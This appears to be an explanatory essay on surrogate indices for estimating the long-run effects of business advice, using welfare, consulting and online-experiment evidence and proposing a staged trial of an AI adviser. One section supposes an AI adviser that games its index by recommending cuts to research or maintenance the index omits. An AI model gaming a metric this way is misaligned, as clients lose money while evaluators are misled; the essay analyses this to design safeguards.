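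An early measure can correlate strongly with the late result and still be a poor guide to how advice affects that result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two reasons. Advice may change the late result in a way the early measure doesn't capture, or something unobserved may affect both measures. For example, a talented founder tends to have higher sales in the first year and higher profit in the fifth. An adviser who raises first-year sales with a discount doesn't make the founder more talented, so the past correlation overstates how much fifth-year profit will rise. In the worst case, advice raises the early measure but lowers the late result, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

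### The surrogate index

One early measure seldom captures everything that advice changes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a single prediction of the late result. For business advice, the method would have three steps:

1. In records of past firms, estimate how the late result depended on the early measures.
2. Use that relationship to predict the late result of every firm in the trial, with and without the adviser.
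3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average for the advised group.

If the relationship is linear, this amounts to

estimated late effect = γ₁ × Δ₁ + γ₂ × Δ₂ + …

Here Δ₁ is the advice's effect on the first early measure, estimated from the trial. The coefficient γ₁ is the change in the late result associated with a one-unit change in that measure in the past data, with the other measures held constant. The past data don't need to show who had an adviser, so ordinary tax or accounting records could be enough.

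The method rests on three assumptions:

- The comparison in the trial is fair, which random assignment ensures.
- The early measures together meet Prentice's condition.
- Firms with the same early measures and starting characteristics go on to the same late results, on average, in the past data and in the trial. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

They prove that the past data and the early trial results can never show these assumptions to be false; only late results can. In the meantime, an evaluator can make Prentice's condition more plausible by including more measures. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who predicts purchases from clicks. Clicks may have predicted purchases well when the adverts were informative, but a misleading advert can attract many clicks and no buyers. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reveal much of the difference.

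### How well the predictions have held up

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian trial of a programme to help welfare recipients look for work, which followed people for nine years. In Riverside county, the trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's late results and used data on 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted the nine-year averages.

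The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a naive method, which assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Early data used | Index | Naive method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 18 months | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 years | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With 18 months of data, the index was almost exactly right. It also predicted that quarterly earnings would rise by $239, and they rose by $249. The naive method's estimate of the effect on employment was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits faded.

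However, the test was easier than it looks, because the late result was an average over all nine years, including the 18 months the researchers had already seen. Those 6 of the 36 quarters contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6 ÷ 36). If a new factory earns nothing until its fourth year, the first 18 months contain none of the earnings an evaluator is trying to predict. The index was also badly wrong after three months, and an evaluator at the time would have had no later results to show that three months was too short.

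When the researchers restored the hidden results, they found that comparability had failed. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. This may have distorted the estimate little, because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when one trial group's results are subtracted from the other's. The estimate depended heavily on Prentice's condition, which passed its test at 18 months. Without that assumption, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

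A broader test gave less encouraging results. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the index to nine trials in poorer countries that had run for 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash grants, psychotherapy and treatment for worms. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the version of the index that the researchers designed for the purpose underestimated it by 0.050, or about half. They suspect that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked. They used each trial's own control group as the past data, so the two samples were about as comparable as possible. An evaluator who has to use older data from other firms may do worse.

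Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. Doing so for a single decision would be risky, because the errors had a standard deviation of 0.089 and, if they were roughly normal, about 29% of the estimates were too high.

They also found no sign that the index was less biased when it fitted the past data better. So if a vendor shows that its early indicators predict year-five profit very accurately among past firms, that is weak evidence that the indicators can measure the effect of its advice.

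The index leaves out much of the random variation in late results, so its standard errors were on average 52% of those from the direct long-run estimates. But its estimates were also about half as large, so on these averages the chance of detecting an effect hardly changed. The index made estimates available earlier but didn't reduce the number of participants needed. In the Californian trial, the estimate didn't shrink, so the extra precision made the effect easier to detect.

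### What online companies have learned

Online companies have the most practice with early indicators, because the large ones run more than 10,000 experiments a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared an index based on 14 days of data with 63 days of data for 1,098 versions of Netflix's service. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65 to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data would have justified launching. High agreement is easy to achieve when few changes work. For example, if one change in twenty is worth launching, a rule that rejects every change is right 95% of the time.

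*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, the early value of the outcome they cared about. The experts mostly judged an indicator by whether it led to the right decision, which may be why this finding seems to conflict with the Californian trial. The naive method did very badly there, but it got the sign right and would have passed the experts' test. A board weighing a gain against a large fee also needs to know the size of the effect.

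In the known reversals, where early gains turned into later losses, a company first gained activity or revenue by using up something it needed later, such as its users' patience. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Other reversals came from games that charged players so heavily that they left. Strategic advice can produce early gains of this kind in many ways.

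### A margin that misleads

Suppose an adviser tells a manufacturer to cut its research spending by 2% of revenue, and first-year profit margin rises by 2 percentage points. In past data, each extra point of margin went with 3% more profit in year five. An index that contains only margin gives:

2 × 3% = a 6% gain

But without the research, the company has fewer new products to sell, which lowers year-five profit by 10%. The true effect is:

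6% − 10% = a 4% loss

Prentice's condition fails here because research affects later profit independently of margin. Two firms with the same margin have different prospects if one reached it by cutting research.

Adding research spending to the index could repair it. Suppose that, among past firms with equal margins, each extra 1% of revenue spent on research went with 5% more profit in year five. If the figure for margin stays at 3%, the new index gives the right answer:

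2 × 3% − 2 × 5% = a 4% loss

The figure for margin may not stay at 3%, though. If high-margin firms also used to spend more on research, some of the original 3% came from that research. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a related error. If past firms with good early results later made further investments, the effect that the index assigns to early results includes the gains from those investments, so its predictions are too high.

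The 5% for research has its own problems. Firms often cut research because they are already struggling, so the past data may exaggerate the damage a cut does. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with such hidden causes. No statistical method helps much if hardly any past firm made a cut this large, or if the research would have paid off only in year eight.

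An evaluator who can't measure everything can still ask how large an unmeasured loss would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Here, any loss above 6% of year-five profit would reverse it. A 2% cut in research could easily cause a loss that large at a company that sells medicines, but is much less likely to at a chain of car parks.

### An adviser that aims at the index

The problem gets worse if developers train an AI adviser to raise the index, or simply keep whichever version scores best. Suppose the adviser can recommend one of three plans to the manufacturer:

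| Plan | Gain in margin | Index with margin only | Index with research added | True effect on year-five profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut research | 2.0 points | +6.0% | −4.0% | −4.0% |
| Cut maintenance and training | 1.8 points | +5.4% | +5.4% | −2.6% |
| Negotiate better prices from suppliers | 1.5 points | +4.5% | +4.5% | +4.5% |

With the original index, the adviser recommends cutting research. Once the evaluator adds research to the index, the adviser recommends cutting maintenance and training instead, which the index still leaves out, and the client still loses money. The best plan ranks first only when the evaluator adds those as well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without the adviser intending it.

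Human managers also cut research to improve their margins, but an AI system can compare thousands of plans, so it is more likely to find the cut that raises them most. It also changes the relationship the index depends on. Past margins rose for many reasons, most of them perhaps healthy, while an adviser trained on the index raises margins in whatever way is easiest. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online services. If activity after seven days has predicted activity after sixty, a team can raise the early figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the old correlation then no longer applies.

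Aiming at an index can still be better than aiming at early revenue alone. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment in which, after the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Policies designed to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. But a strategic adviser that can rearrange a whole budget has many more ways to exploit whatever the index omits than a system that decides which customers to target.

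One safeguard is to withhold some measures from the developer, such as staff departures, customer complaints and postponed repairs. If the index rises while these get worse, the adviser is probably raising the index in a way that doesn't reflect real improvement.

### What the practices score would have predicted

The Colombian consulting trial allows a rough test of a popular early indicator, the management practices score. After one year, both individual and group consulting had raised the score by 8 to 9 percentage points. The control group shows how the score was related to a late result. Among those firms, according to the ten-year follow-up by Iacovone and colleagues, each extra point at the start went with a chance of surviving until September 2024 that was 1.3 percentage points higher. A one-measure index would therefore have predicted, for both kinds of consulting:

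8.5 × 1.3 ≈ 11 percentage points more survival

The actual estimate was 13.2 points for group consulting, close to the prediction, and −7.5 points for individual consulting. Both the prediction and the results are imprecise, and the gap between them for individual consulting is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, if the errors are independent). The comparison between the two arms is stronger evidence against the score. Equal gains in the score imply equal survival, but survival clearly differed between the arms. If the gains really were equal, the kind of consulting affected survival in a way the score didn't capture, so the score alone fails Prentice's condition for survival.

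The ten-year results for sales and profits are inconclusive, because they are compatible with the kinds of consulting having equal effects, as the score implies. The score was therefore a reasonable sign that consulting could help, but it was poor at predicting which kind would keep firms open.

One reason may be that the score partly measured what the consultants taught. The National Productivity Center, which ran the programme, had also developed the assessment. At the start of the trial, the score correlated only weakly (0.26) with a well-known international management survey. Iacovone and colleagues also found that changes in the score were not correlated with changes in that survey or in a second one. Even so, the Center's score predicted business results better than either survey did, and both surveys seem to have been noisy.

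A plain average of 141 practices may also give too much weight to the wrong ones. In the control group, firms that survived had started with marketing scores 12.6 points higher than firms that closed, but human resources scores only 3.7 points higher. A surrogate index would use weights estimated from data, but 13 closed firms are far too few to estimate them.

A year after the programme, 54% of the firms in the group arm said they were still occasionally in touch with other members. An evaluator could have added this contact to the index, but would have struggled to decide how much weight to give it, because ordinary business records don't show whether firms keep in touch after sharing a consultant. AI advice may raise the same difficulty if it helps firms in a new way, because no past data can show how much that help is worth.

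### A staged evaluation of an AI adviser

The workshop experts concluded that validating an index requires at least some long-run experiments. A trial of an AI adviser could provide early evidence and, over time, show how far to trust that evidence.

Suppose a bank or an accounting software company recruits 8,000 firms and gives a random half of them access to the AI adviser. The other half keep whatever tools and consultants they already use. They should not receive the adviser a year later as a reward for taking part, because that would end the long-run comparison. David McKenzie warns in Development Impact's *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance* that long follow-ups are much harder when a programme reaches the control group in a later phase.

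Before the trial starts, the researchers publish a list of early indicators, with weights estimated from older records. The list should include things a short-sighted plan would sacrifice, such as research, maintenance and training. The researchers also get each firm's consent, and the authorities' permission, to link its data to tax and payroll records for ten years. In Colombia, researchers could not get permission to link their original practices scores to the government's manufacturing survey.

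With each recommendation, the adviser records two forecasts of the client's sales and profit in two and five years, one if the client follows the advice and one if it doesn't. Each firm can test only one of these forecasts, but the trial can check the average difference between them. If the adviser predicts that following its recommendations will raise two-year sales by an average of 8%, and clients follow 60% of them, advised firms should sell about 5% more than the control group, provided that clients follow the better and worse recommendations equally often.

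The researchers track adoption through invoices, payroll and bank records as well as surveys, and they look for the same actions in the control group. They also record which version of the model gave each piece of advice. They agree to keep following firms whatever the early results are. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually end experiments with very large early effects, good or bad, so the long-run evidence lacks the most extreme cases.

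**At six months**, the researchers can tell whether firms use the adviser and whether it changes their decisions. If advised firms make the same decisions as the control group, the adviser has probably added little so far. The researchers can also check whether its forecasts of near-term events in its clients' markets are more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend continues. The index gives a first, untested estimate of the long-run effect. These results could justify withdrawing an adviser that makes clients cut maintenance across the board, but not letting an adviser choose the site of a factory.

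**At two years**, tax records show the effect on sales, profit and survival so far. For advice on prices or stock, this may be enough to decide whether to keep paying for it. For a new factory or product line, most of the costs but few of the benefits have arrived by then, so a fall in profit is not evidence of bad advice. The researchers should decide in advance which kinds of recommendation they will judge at this point. They can also run the first real test of the index by checking how well it predicts the two-year results from the six-month data. If its predictions are far off, they have little reason to trust its prediction for year five.

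**At five years**, the trial measures the effect on profit directly, at least for commitments that have had time to pay off. If log profit has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with profit before the trial, a trial with 4,000 firms in each group can reliably detect an average gain of about 5.6%. If only 65% of firms follow the advice, the gain among those firms would have to be nearly 9% to be detected as reliably.

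The 95% interval would extend about 3.8 percentage points on either side of the result. That is easily precise enough to show that an index was wrong if it predicted a 6% gain when the true effect was a 4% loss, but not to distinguish a true gain of 4% from one of 6%. A close match between the index and the result would therefore be encouraging but could still be luck. More trials, with different advisers and kinds of firm, would show whether the index works consistently.

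By then, the model that gave the first advice will be long out of date, but the index may still be useful. If it has predicted the five-year results well in several trials, evaluators can use it to judge a new model's advice after six months, as long as that advice works in similar ways. They should still start a new long trial every year or two, because a newer model's advice may raise the index in a way that no earlier model's did.
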